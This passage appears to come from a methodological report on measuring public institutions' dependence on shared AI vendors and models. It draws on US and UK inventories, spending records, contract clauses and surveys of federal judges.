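| OpenAI | 1 | 4 | "Open AI", and "Microsoft / OpenAI" twice |
| Thomson Reuters | 3 | 4 | "Westlaw" |
| LexisNexis | 0 | 2 | "Lexis Nexis" and "NexisXplore" |

Searching for the name anywhere in the field would catch NEC, Microsoft and Axon. It would still miss "Open AI" because of the space, and it would not link Westlaw to its owner, Thomson Reuters. To make that link, the monitor needs a table of brands and their owners, which it can build once and reuse for every country's data.

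The register should keep the original text in a column beside the cleaned name, because untidy entries sometimes hold the best information. "NEC (algorithm only)" separates the maker of the face-matching software from whoever supplied the rest of the system. Immigration and Customs Enforcement explains in the vendor field that it has no contract with NEC and uses the company's software through Customs and Border Protection. NEC is therefore a second-rank supplier to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and a failure at the border agency would cut off both agencies. The Social Security Administration twice entered "Microsoft / OpenAI", which probably means an OpenAI model bought through Microsoft. The register should list Microsoft as vendor and OpenAI as developer, with a low evidence grade until the agency confirms it.

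Some entries are inconsistent. The Justice Department lists Motorola as the vendor of a product called "Thomson Reuters Vigilant Vehicle Manager", and the monitor should keep both names and ask about the discrepancy. Eleven other entries name no company: four read "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)", four "AI Service Provider", two "Not available" and one "Vendor proprietary". These are missing data, but software that counts filled cells will treat them as answers. One energy laboratory entered "Python", a programming language.

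### Bounds for missing vendors

Agencies filled in the vendor field for 115 of the 445 high-impact entries. Eleven of those contain placeholders, so 104 entries have usable vendor information and 341 have none.

Five of the 104 usable entries, or 4.8 percent, name Microsoft. This is not a reliable estimate of Microsoft's share of the whole group, because the blank entries differ from the filled ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half the total, and named a vendor for none of them. Homeland Security and Justice supplied 91 of the 115 filled entries, mostly for police work such as face matching and licence-plate reading, so the sample is a poor guide to what veterans' hospitals use.

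The alternative is to work out the lowest and highest values that the data allow. Let N be the number of entries, k the number that name the company, and m the number with no usable vendor. If none of the missing entries belongs to the company, its share is k/N. If all of them do, its share is (k + m)/N. For Microsoft:

- Lower bound: 5/445, or 1.1 percent.
- Upper bound: (5 + 341)/445, or 77.8 percent.

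The gap between the bounds is m/N for every company, here 76.6 percentage points. The upper bounds of different companies can't all be true together, because a missing entry that belongs wholly to Microsoft can't also belong wholly to NEC. Anyone who uses these figures to calculate a concentration index has to allocate each missing entry only once, then find the allocations that give the lowest and highest index.

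Bounds this wide are discouraging, but there are several ways to narrow them without guessing.

One option is to look at a smaller group with better data. The Department of Homeland Security lists 55 high-impact uses, 30 of them with usable vendor information. NEC appears in nine, so its share is at least 16 percent (9/55). If it also supplies all 25 uses without usable vendor information, its share is 62 percent (34/55). A fault in the Japanese company's face-matching software could therefore affect at least nine of these uses.

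The analyst can also read the rest of the entry. Government Executive lists one Veterans Affairs use as "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". Forescout is a security company, so the title names the vendor even though the vendor field is blank. If the "buy or build" answer shows that an agency built the system entirely by itself, there is no outside vendor, and the analyst can take the entry out of m. The entry stays missing at the model layer, since an in-house chatbot may well run on a bought model. However, Brookings found that only a little over 1,600 entries in the whole inventory have any detail on how the agency developed the system.

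The remaining information has to come from the agencies, and Veterans Affairs is the one to ask first. A full answer from it would settle 215 of the 341 missing entries and narrow the gap between the bounds from 77 points to 28. No other agency's answer would narrow the gap by half as much.

The 102 Copilot entries make up 2.8 percent of the 3,611 entries. That share is a minimum, because many entries don't name the product. The 25 entries that name Anthropic's Claude were also a minimum when agencies filed them, but they no longer describe current use, because the administration later ordered agencies to stop using the company's software.

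### One entry can cover a whole agency

Counting inventory entries would mislead a monitor even if the list of vendors were complete, because OMB lets agencies report each of twenty common uses once, however many offices rely on it. Some of these uses are trivial, such as unlocking a phone with a face or planning a travel route. Others, such as drafting documents, summarising long reports and searching the agency's own information, make up much of an inspector's or auditor's work. The guidance requires an agency only to certify that these common uses exist, so the tools that most staff share can have the least detailed records.

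Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the big agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, FedScoop reports. If an agency lists one assistant that all 10,000 staff use and nine specialist tools from nine other vendors, each with 20 users, the assistant's vendor supplies 10 percent of the agency's AI by number of entries, but 98 percent when entries are weighted by number of users.

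A count of entries can also include the same tool or supplier more than once. The border agency and the immigration agency each list Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition tool that uses NEC's software. The FBI lists three licence-plate readers separately and gives the supplier of each as "AI Service Provider", which may or may not be the same company.

Before calculating any share, the monitor should merge entries that describe the same product in the same institution and record the number of users for each remaining entry. Some agencies help by listing their commercial products separately. The Federal Reserve Board, which supervises banks, posts its common uses and its individual uses in separate files (Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026)).

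User numbers are often uncertain. In the written question *AQW 45093/22-27* (2026), Patsy McGlone, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, asked about AI in the Department for Infrastructure. The minister replied that all staff had Microsoft Copilot Chat, that 109 had the more advanced licensed version, and that the department held no information on individual use. An inventory can therefore give Microsoft's regular users only as a range, from fewer than 109 to the whole department.

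### A study of the statistical agencies

The best attempt so far to measure supplier concentration from the US inventory covers the main federal statistical agencies, which publish the figures on jobs, prices and population that legislators and reporters use to judge a government. Webb compared these agencies' entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that a single vendor supplied 46 percent of the "Buy" track, the tools that agencies purchased.

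The inventory roughly doubled between the two years, so a category can lose share even if no agency has dropped anything. Twenty statistical tools make up 20 percent of a list of 100 but 10 percent of a list of 200. Anyone using these files will face this problem, and much of Webb's method is devoted to separating such dilution from real changes in the mix of tools. On this analysis, the growth was mainly in general office assistants and tools for programmers, and systems that produce the official statistics grew much less. Losing the main vendor would therefore probably slow the agencies' staff before it stopped a monthly jobs report.

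Webb attributes the concentration to the timing of approvals under FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services as secure enough for agencies. The agencies had not set out to favour one supplier. If that is right, the approval list is a common cause that affects every agency at once, including regulators and inspectors general, and monitors can track it. When only one company's assistant has approval, overlap is likely to follow across the government a few months later. The explanation also suggests that concentration could ease as rivals gain approval, unless staff have by then built their work around the first tool.

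The 46 percent is a share of entries, so it has the weaknesses of any such count. For example, the vendor of an office-wide assistant could account for a far larger share of the agencies' work than of the entries.

### The British register

Britain publishes one document per algorithmic tool. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) has given public bodies a template for describing their tools since 2022, and the government has been making it compulsory for departments in stages since March 2024, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The register held 157 records on 23 November 2026. An earlier compilation, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, put 136 records from 73 public bodies into a single data set, so a monitor does not have to copy them page by page.

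The difference between 157 and 3,611 comes more from different rules than from different amounts of AI. A tool needs a British record only if it significantly influences a decision with public effect or deals directly with the public (UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*). An assistant that summarises evidence for an official may meet neither test. The rules cover government departments, but they cover arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent organisations that include many regulators, only if those bodies deliver public or frontline services or deal directly with the public. A regulator that supervises companies and rarely deals with the public could therefore be out of scope. The courts, Parliament and the National Audit Office are not government departments and have no duty to publish.

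The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also has a procedure for sensitive information. A missing record may therefore mean that the body has no such tool, that the tool falls below the threshold, that the body is out of scope, that the information is sensitive, or that nobody has written the record yet. The register entry should be "unknown" unless the body confirms the reason.

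The UK government's publication target for the end of 2025 covered only tools that departments had identified by March of that year, and it left out arm's-length bodies (*Working in the open*). The page nonetheless describes the result as a full picture of how central government services use data and algorithms, which is an overstatement given how quickly departments were adopting new tools.

In the written answer *Government Departments*, technology minister Murray (2026) explained that a team requesting money for a tool within scope must promise to publish a record before it receives the funds. This is a sensible way to enforce publication for new purchases, but it is likely to miss AI features that suppliers add to software a department already pays for, because nobody has to request a new budget.

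Where a record exists, it improves on the American file by giving the supplier's official registration number, so different spellings of a company's name don't matter. But the supplier field may name a contractor rather than the company that supplies the underlying model. The record for Assist, a tool for government communications staff (Cabinet Office), lists four small contractors, all with British registration numbers. An information request in November 2026 showed that ten of eleven Cabinet Office tools rely on models from American firms. An analyst who counted vendors from records like the one for Assist would instead see a varied, domestic market.

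Some records include the model in an unexpected section. Redbox was an assistant that officials built for the civil service. In the section of its record on what staff did before the tool existed, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explains that Redbox gives civil servants access to "Microsoft/OpenAI models". A program that read only the supplier field would classify Redbox as built in-house. Anyone extracting data from these records should search the whole text for the names of models and developers, and save the sentences that contain them as evidence.

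Ministers' answers confirm that nobody in government keeps the fuller list. When asked in May 2025 which language models the public sector used, Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, referred to the transparency register. Murray gave a similar reply in February 2026 when asked whether a register of AI systems existed, and eleven days later stated that no single mandatory mechanism "centrally tallies every operational tool". Without such a tally, central government can hardly know how many tools share a model.

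Australia provides even less information. Since February 2025 most federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that University of Sydney researchers found many of these statements hard to locate or uninformative. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* adds that Australia has no public central list of which agencies have complied and no penalty for those that haven't. Each statement covers an entire agency, so even a good one may not list each tool separately. The American file is the most useful of the three for measuring shared suppliers, despite its blanks, because it is a single table with a vendor column.

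### Asking directly

A freedom of information request can reveal the layers of an AI system that public lists omit, such as the underlying models. The Guardian story *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, preserved by News Sniffer, reports that an earlier British request had already revealed which models were behind Consult, Lex, Parlex and Redbox, four of the government's own tools. Freedom of information laws also cover some institutions that the inventories leave out. Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to both Houses of Parliament and the National Audit Office, but not to the courts. The American act covers neither Congress nor the federal courts.

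The wording of an information request affects what it reveals. A requester asked New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025), which reviews the quality of the country's regulation, for its approved AI tools, the conditions on their use, the number of paid licences and the completed risk assessments. The requester added that licence costs were not needed, which removed an obvious ground for refusal. The ministry granted the request in part and listed Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Gemini and Napkin AI. Anthropic is a company, so a follow-up question would have to establish which of its products staff use and whether they reach it directly or through another vendor.

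A request designed for a dependence register would ask for:

1. the exact name and edition of each AI tool approved for staff;
2. the model and version behind each tool on a stated date, with its developer and cloud host;
3. the number of licences or authorised users, without prices;
4. the security and privacy assessments for each tool, which often describe where the data go;
5. any record of the tasks for which staff use it.

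The request should also ask the institution to state, for each item, whether it is refusing to release the information or does not hold it. The second answer is common. Thomas (2026) reported from one such request, in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, that the British Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce. The register needs separate codes for "withheld" and "not held" because an institution that withholds the name of its model may still have a plan for losing access to it, while one that doesn't know which model it uses can't tell which of its work to check when that model fails.

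## Procurement and spending records

Spending records are less selective than AI inventories, which list only the tools that an agency's staff recognised as AI and chose to describe. An agency has to record most contracts, whether or not its staff consider the product to be AI. The records usually give the supplier's legal name, the office that placed the order, the amount, and the start and end dates, which help a monitor judge how soon an institution could leave a supplier or lose it. US spending records also cover the Defense Department, which the US inventory leaves out.

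Spending records rarely give the task, the number of users or the model, so the monitor has to match them with inventory entries. This matching is difficult even with inside access. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors picked possible cases from the public inventories and the news, then had to ask agency officials whether each one involved a contract. Officials also told them about a recent use that was missing from the public inventory.

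### From search terms to suppliers

The main US source is USAspending.gov, the government's public database of contracts and grants. Searching it for "artificial intelligence" misses many records, because contracting staff write short descriptions and may enter an AI research assistant as "legal subscription". A better method is to search for the names of products, vendors and owners, with the same table of brands and owners used to clean up the inventory.

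Many purchases have two stages. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, or an individual agency signs an umbrella contract with a maximum value, and offices then place orders under it. If an umbrella contract has a maximum value of $50 million and two offices order $3 million and $2 million of services, adding all three records gives $55 million, although the government has committed only $5 million. The monitor should count the orders, which identify the institution, and record the umbrella contract's identification number in a separate column, because institutions that order under the same contract share its terms and may have to renegotiate at the same time.

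Ceilings are especially misleading for the newest AI deals. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Measuring by ceiling gives each company a quarter of the total, however much the department later orders from it. The deals were "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the normal purchasing rules, and GAO has warned that such agreements may be less transparent.

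Each US record also has an identifier for the supplier and usually the name of its parent company. These identify the company that received the money, which may be a reseller. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI's current federal offer is available by three routes. The same product could therefore appear under three different suppliers.

| How the agency buys ChatGPT | Supplier in the spending record | Document that identifies the product |
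|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI | OpenAI | The order |
| Through a reseller | The reseller | The reseller's itemised quote |
| Through a cloud marketplace | The cloud company | The itemised cloud bill |

If the document in the last column is unavailable, the vendor and model cells should read "unknown", and the monitor can calculate the lowest and highest possible shares as it does for blank inventory entries.

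Security authorisations are a useful cross-check on contract records. Under OMB's guidance on buying AI, an official has to authorise each AI system before an agency deploys it. FedRAMP's public catalogue lists approved cloud services and, for many, the agencies that have authorised them. An authorisation does not prove that anyone uses the service, but an agency that has authorised a service and has no matching contract may be getting it free, through a reseller or inside a larger subscription.

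### AI that no one asked for

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts and some alignment with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Any spending total depends on which purchases an analyst can recognise as AI, and GAO's report explains why some are hard to identify.

GAO's auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, reading 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. In some cases the agency set out to buy AI, and in others the vendor introduced it when the agency had no specific requirement for it. GSA, for example, bought software to track building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. The auditors chose the 13 cases for variety and warn that the sample can't be generalised, so it doesn't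 show how often vendors introduce AI that agencies didn't require.

GAO sees an advantage in vendor-driven purchases because agencies get upgrades sooner. But the contract may have no terms on AI, which raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. Dependence can also begin without a new purchase. If an audit office renews its document software and the new version includes an assistant that picks out relevant passages, the spending record will show the same supplier and product as before. To catch such cases, the monitor can compare renewal dates with the vendor's release notes, then ask the office whether it has turned the feature on.

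A contract can also continue after an agency stops using the tool. GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had kept the vendor of its damage-assessment system for another 12 months, but officials reported in February 2026 that the system was no longer in use.

### Why a dollar price says nothing about dependence

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. *A Dollar a Year* (Token Runner, 2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) instead gives Anthropic's price as $1 per user. At that price, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $10,000 instead of $1, which is still a small sum.

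Suppose an agency pays 47 cents for Gemini, which 10,000 of its staff use, and $500,000 for a specialist tool with 20 users. Google then accounts for about 0.0001 percent of the agency's AI spending but 99.8 percent of its AI users. Adjusting the spending figures cannot correct this mismatch, because the price is unrelated to use.

GSA's own estimate suggests how much is missing from the records. GSA credits OneGov's AI deals with saving $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million federal employees, or roughly $400 each. Token Runner notes that GSA calculated the savings against list prices and that nobody has audited them. The savings also reflect what the tools would have cost, so they are a poor guide to how many employees use them.

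Recent price changes will distort comparisons over time. OpenAI replaced its $1 offer with half-price billing by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, from October 2026 until the end of 2028. Anthropic, which is still in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, followed with a 40 percent discount on tokens. Google's 47-cent price lasts until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). A chart of spending in these months could show OpenAI's share jumping from almost nothing while Google's stays close to zero, even if no employee had changed tools.

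Token bills at least rise with use, but a few people can account for most of a bill. Wilkinson quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who makes this point about company budgets. If 990 inspectors each use 100,000 tokens a month and ten programmers each use 100 million, the programmers account for 91 percent of the bill. A supplier could lose all the inspectors' work and its revenue would fall by only 9 percent. Three other measures are closer to dependence:

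| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Staff with an account | Includes people who never log in |
| Active users | Staff who used the tool in, say, each of the last three months | Treats a headline idea and a legal ruling alike |
| Tasks | Share of a named task that staff do with the tool | Someone has to ask, observe or sample the work |

The register needs the share of each task. Counts of seats and active users can show where to look first, and they limit how much work could depend directly on a tool. If only 30 of an audit office's 300 staff have accounts, the work of the other 270 cannot depend on it directly. Company announcements usually give the loosest figure, the number of people who could use a tool. Will reports that over a million government employees had access to ChatGPT under OpenAI's earlier agreements, and that the company says its new agreement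 extends access to about 23 million people at every level of government.

Better figures may soon exist because the new agreement requires OpenAI to give GSA data on use and savings, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which also lists a progress check after one year. The offer is open to Congress and the federal courts. Neither has to answer freedom of information requests, but GSA does, so it could become the only place where outsiders can request figures on ChatGPT use by Congress and the courts. That will work only if OpenAI reports each customer separately and GSA does not withhold the figures as commercially confidential. Asking the companies is less promising, since a Google executive told IT Brew in *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships* that the company does not disclose agencies' data or uses and leaves that decision to government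 leaders.

### British spending and the cloud layer

Britain has better figures for cloud computing than for AI. The Next Web's *Britain’s public sector runs on US cloud* (2026) reports an analysis of spending data by the trade publication Computer Weekly, which found that 95 percent of central and local public bodies bought from the largest cloud companies in 2023/24. The figure rises to 99 percent of more than 1,100 organisations if it includes software that runs on those companies' platforms. Major technology suppliers received £17.7 billion, of which £9.9 billion went to the big cloud companies or their resellers. The Ministry of Defence spent the most, at £1.09 billion, followed by the tax authority at £1.01 billion.

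The analysis sensibly counts resellers with the companies whose services they sell, and it leaves little doubt that most British public bodies share a few cloud suppliers. But a measure that gives the same result for 99 percent of organisations can't distinguish a regulator that stores old files with Amazon from one that runs its whole complaints system there. The totals also reveal little about watchdogs, whose budgets are tiny compared with the Ministry of Defence's.

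Switching cloud suppliers seems difficult. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power and that customers rarely switch. It accepted voluntary commitments on the fees for moving data out and on making services work together. Until an institution has tested a switch, it should probably score low on cloud substitutability, even if it could replace its AI product within a day.

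The figures do not show which AI models are in use, partly because the 2023/24 financial year ended before much of the government's current AI buying, and partly because the cloud companies sell models from several developers. Suppose one regulator pays Amazon to store documents, a second pays Amazon for access to Claude, and a third pays Google for access to Claude. Spending data would show that the first two share a cloud provider, but not that the second and third share a model and its errors.

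Central government departments publish payments above £25,000, and English councils publish those above £500. Anyone who wants to extend the British analysis to AI can start with these records, but would then have to request the itemised bill behind each large payment to a cloud company or reseller.

### Courts, legislatures and newsrooms

USAspending mainly covers executive agencies and omits most purchases by Congress and the federal courts. The House of Representatives publishes its payments every quarter and the Senate twice a year. Both name the payees, so a monitor can search the records for vendors and resellers. For the federal courts, vendors' announcements may be the best public evidence, as they were for the 2025 Thomson Reuters contract. In England and Wales, an agency of the Ministry of Justice runs the courts, so the courts' payments are mixed in with those of a department whose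 decisions judges review.

American state courts and legislatures may buy through contracts their own state has already negotiated, or through cooperative agreements, in which one state runs the competition and others adopt the result. The monitor should search the records of the state that signed the contract as well as those of the institution that uses it.

Privately owned newsrooms have no duty to publish what they buy. Press releases are biased towards deals that both sides want to advertise, and many company reports that mention AI do not name the supplier. The BBC is a partial exception because it has to follow public purchasing rules, although Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover information the broadcaster holds for journalism. For most newsrooms, the monitor has to rely on surveys, interviews and voluntary disclosure.

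### Contract terms that would make dependence measurable

Most of these gaps would close if contracts required suppliers to provide the missing facts, but few seem to. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of provisions were boilerplate and only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more.

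The federal government now has a standard AI clause that can be used to test the idea. GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June, and the final version took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to purchasing practice that applies immediately while formal rulemaking follows (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause's main purpose is to protect government data, so it is only partly useful for monitoring dependence.

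| Useful contract term | What it would show | What the federal clause provides |
|---|---|---|
| List of each feature's model, version, developer and cloud | The layers in the register | Partial: evidence of checks on subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice of every model change | When earlier test results stop applying | Partial: a seven-day rule for changes that make the model materially worse |
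| Access to the new model, with a right to test it | Whether errors have changed | Yes |
| Reports of active users by office and task | Share of work | None; it may make usage records harder to get |
| Export of data, prompts and settings in a usable form | Time needed to switch | Agencies must also rely on separate OMB guidance |
| No new AI feature without a written order | When dependence began | Partial: it covers AI-enabled office software |

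The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and AI-enabled document tools when the AI is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). That might have included a chatbot like the one in GSA's maintenance software. The clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only on its internal systems. If a consultancy drafts an inspection report with a model and the agency never uses the tool, the clause creates no record of the model. Contracting officers can decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so older ones may never include it.

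An earlier draft came closer to the register. The June version defined four roles in an AI supply chain (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider), according to PubKGroup. Contractors would have had to pass its requirements down the entire chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Companies objected, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia argued that the developer of a freely downloadable model may never receive any government data and could not meet the requirements.

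GSA removed the four definitions. A subcontractor now means a company that processes, transmits or handles government data. This definition is sensible for protecting data, but like a subprocessor list, it can miss the developer of a base model, such as Alibaba in the case of Thomson Reuters' Thomson.

The seven-day rule on model changes applies when a change materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance, and the contractor is the first to judge whether it does. A vendor that moved a court's research tool from one developer's model to another's might consider the change an improvement and give no notice under the rule. The court could then start making the same errors as an audit office that already used the second model. Any change of developer should therefore trigger a notice, even if the new model is better.

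The clause is more helpful on testing. Zava (2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*) points out that it combines notice of a model change with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. A regulator could run the same set of past cases through both models and record where the answers differ. The government may also run automated checks for bias and accuracy, and suspend a model at any time. These powers help an overseer, but they give officials leverage over the supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the final wording still leaves some room for an official to try to coerce a vendor, though less than earlier drafts did.

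Usage figures may become harder to obtain. The final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works, or that support inferences about its non-public workloads and priorities. A table of active users by office could easily fit this definition. A supplier asked for such a table would have a contractual reason to refuse, so the monitor should ask the institution instead. Institutions could avoid the problem by reserving the right in their contracts to publish monthly user totals and model names.

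In its guidance, OMB tells agencies to include terms on vendor lock-in and to encourage bids that let them move data and models elsewhere. The first draft of the clause also had requirements on portability and barriers to alternative vendors, as LexBlog noted. The final version caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order when the termination is the contractor's fault. An agency that expects to spend more than that on replacing a tool should budget for the rest. The most useful portability term would require an annual rehearsal in which the supplier exports one office's data and settings and the agency times how long it takes to resume work elsewhere.

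Zava suggests that private buyers copy the structure of the federal clause but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A newspaper or a state court would have much less. Buying together would strengthen their position, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that cooperative purchasing can concentrate risk by tying many governments to the same terms. Institutions could reduce that risk by agreeing on common wording for disclosure, testing and export while each chooses its own supplier and signs its own contract.

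## Surveys of judges, legislators and journalists

Inventories and spending records cover courts, parliaments and newsrooms poorly, so the best evidence about them often comes from surveying the people who work there. Staff can report tools that appear in no contract, such as a clerk's personal chatbot account, and the tasks they use them for. Most researchers design these surveys to measure adoption, the proportion of people who use AI at all. To learn about suppliers from the results, a monitor has to distinguish a supplier's reach, the proportion of people who use any of its products, from its share, its portion of the group's AI use. Shares add up to 100 percent, but reach figures can add up to much more because many people use several tools.

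### Federal judges

The most useful of these surveys covers federal judges in the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to 502 judges, chosen at random from a list of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of those, 112 (22.3 percent) replied.

Random selection keeps researchers from surveying mostly AI enthusiasts. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a report from the National Center for State Courts in which every participating judge used generative AI. The participants were known early adopters, so the 100 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many judges in general use it.

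LawSites, a legal technology blog, published usage percentages for six of the twelve tools in the survey. The counts in this table are calculated from those percentages and the 112 replies.

| Tool | Judges reporting any use | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed tool | 61.6% (69) | 52–70% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research or Deep Research | 38.4% (43) | 30–48% |
| ChatGPT | 28.6% (32) | 21–38% |
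| Claude | 0.9% (1) | 0.2–5% |
| Harvey | 0% | 0–3% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which remains reliable when very few people choose an option. With p as the proportion, n as the number of replies and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If the 112 judges were a random sample, intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. A result of zero doesn't rule out some use. For example, the upper limit for Harvey is 3 percent, which would be about 57 of the 1,738 judges.

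Westlaw's lead over ChatGPT may be due to chance. Westlaw's AI has 11 more users, but the same judges answered both questions, so the comparison depends on the judges who use only one of the two tools. On McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, a gap of 11 is unlikely to be chance only if at least 22 of the 32 ChatGPT users also use Westlaw's AI. The published percentages don't show how many do.

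The intervals allow for chance in which judges received the questionnaire, but not for the 390 who did not reply. The method for missing vendor names in the US inventory also works here. If none of the 390 uses Westlaw's AI, 43 of the 502 judges in the sample use it, or 9 percent. If all of them do, the total is 433 of 502, or 86 percent.

Neither extreme is plausible, but even a moderate difference between the judges who replied and those who didn't would matter. If those who didn't reply use Westlaw's AI at half the rate of those who did, its reach falls to 23 percent, which is outside the interval in the table. If they use it at 1.5 times the rate, its reach rises to 53 percent. LawSites notes that judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer, and that some may have under-reported or over-reported their use because of how they thought it would look.

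LawSites' percentages for different types of judge imply replies from 31 bankruptcy, 32 magistrate, 43 district and 6 appeals judges. Northwestern Engineering gives the numbers in the original sample as 92, 177, 182 and 51. Response rates were therefore about 34 percent for bankruptcy judges, 18 percent for magistrates, 24 percent for district judges and 12 percent for appeals judges. Bankruptcy judges were also the most frequent users of AI, apart from the six appeals judges. Correcting for these different response rates raises the proportion of judges who use any tool only from 61.6 to 63.4 percent, and that rise depends on the six appeals judges, all of whom seem to use AI.

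Within each type, the judges who replied may still differ from those who didn't. The best remedy would be to telephone a random 50 of the 390 who didn't reply and ask only which tools they use. If 20 percent of those 50 used Westlaw's AI, the corrected figure would be 0.223 × 38.4 + 0.777 × 20, or 24 percent. These calls would improve the estimate more than emailing several hundred extra judges, most of whom wouldn't reply either.

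The researchers listed CoCounsel separately from Westlaw's AI, although Thomson Reuters sells both. The figure for Westlaw's AI was 38.4 percent, but LawSites and Northwestern Engineering don't give CoCounsel's. If it was about 21 percent, Thomson Reuters would reach between 38.4 percent of the judges (if every CoCounsel user also uses Westlaw's AI) and about 59 percent (if nobody uses both).

For two products with reach a and b, in a survey where a proportion u use any tool at all, the supplier's reach lies between

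max(a, b) and min(a + b, u).

Whatever CoCounsel's real figure is, no supplier can have reached more than 61.6 percent of the judges who replied, because the rest use none of the tools. The courts buy both Thomson Reuters products under one contract, so many judges probably use both, and the company's true figure may be nearer to 38 percent than to 59. The Northwestern team holds the unprocessed data and could settle the matter by counting the judges who ticked either box, so a monitor should ask it for that number.

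The share of judges who use an AI product also differs from the share who depend on the model behind it. One judge in the survey reported using Claude, and only rarely. But the edition of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released eight months after the survey probably uses Claude for reasoning, so judges who have never used Claude directly may now depend on it.

The 61.6 percent includes judges who have tried a tool once or twice. LawSites reports that 5.4 percent of judges use AI daily (6 judges), 17 percent weekly (19), 19.6 percent monthly (22) and 19.6 percent rarely (22). If daily means 20 days a month, weekly 4, monthly 1, and rarely one day in four months, the 69 users together have about 224 days of use a month. The six daily users account for 120 of those days. They could all use the same product, and its supplier would then lose more than half of the judges' AI use if they switched.

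This weighting also widens the gap between legal tools and general chatbots. Six judges use legal tools daily and 11 weekly, compared with one and 11 for general chatbots. Legal tools have 17 regular users against 12, or 59 percent of the total. Counted in days of use, they have 164 against 64, or 72 percent.

Answers depend on how the question is worded. When given a list of AI tools, 38.4 percent of judges said they had never used any of them for work, but when asked about tasks, 50.9 percent said they do not use AI in their work. Some judges who had tried a tool probably did not think of themselves as users. Anyone who tracks adoption by comparing one survey's list of tools with another survey's yes-or-no question could mistake this difference for a trend.

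The most common use of AI is legal research, by 30 percent of judges, followed by document review, by 15.5 percent. Only 1.8 percent use AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing, and 4.5 percent use it to inform decisions. Judges report more research use by others in their chambers (39.8 percent), but some are guessing (one wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI"), so clerks need their own questionnaire. PYMNTS notes that two judges acknowledged the year before that staff had used AI to help draft court orders that turned out to contain errors.

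The judges' own rules also influence which supplier they depend on. Some who formally prohibit AI make an exception for Westlaw, and one who encourages it does so only within Westlaw or Lexis. Trusting familiar companies is reasonable for a single chambers, but across the judiciary it directs the permitted use of AI to one or two vendors. A stricter policy can therefore lower adoption while raising concentration, and a monitor that tracks only adoption will record this as an improvement.

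### Parliaments

Surveys of judges sample individuals, whereas in surveys of parliaments one official usually answers for a whole chamber. COSAC (2026), a conference of committees from the parliaments of the European Union, asked about AI in a questionnaire with a deadline of 9 February. It received 36 of a possible 37 replies, so sampling error hardly matters. But an official may not know what AI colleagues are using, or may read a question differently from an official in another country.

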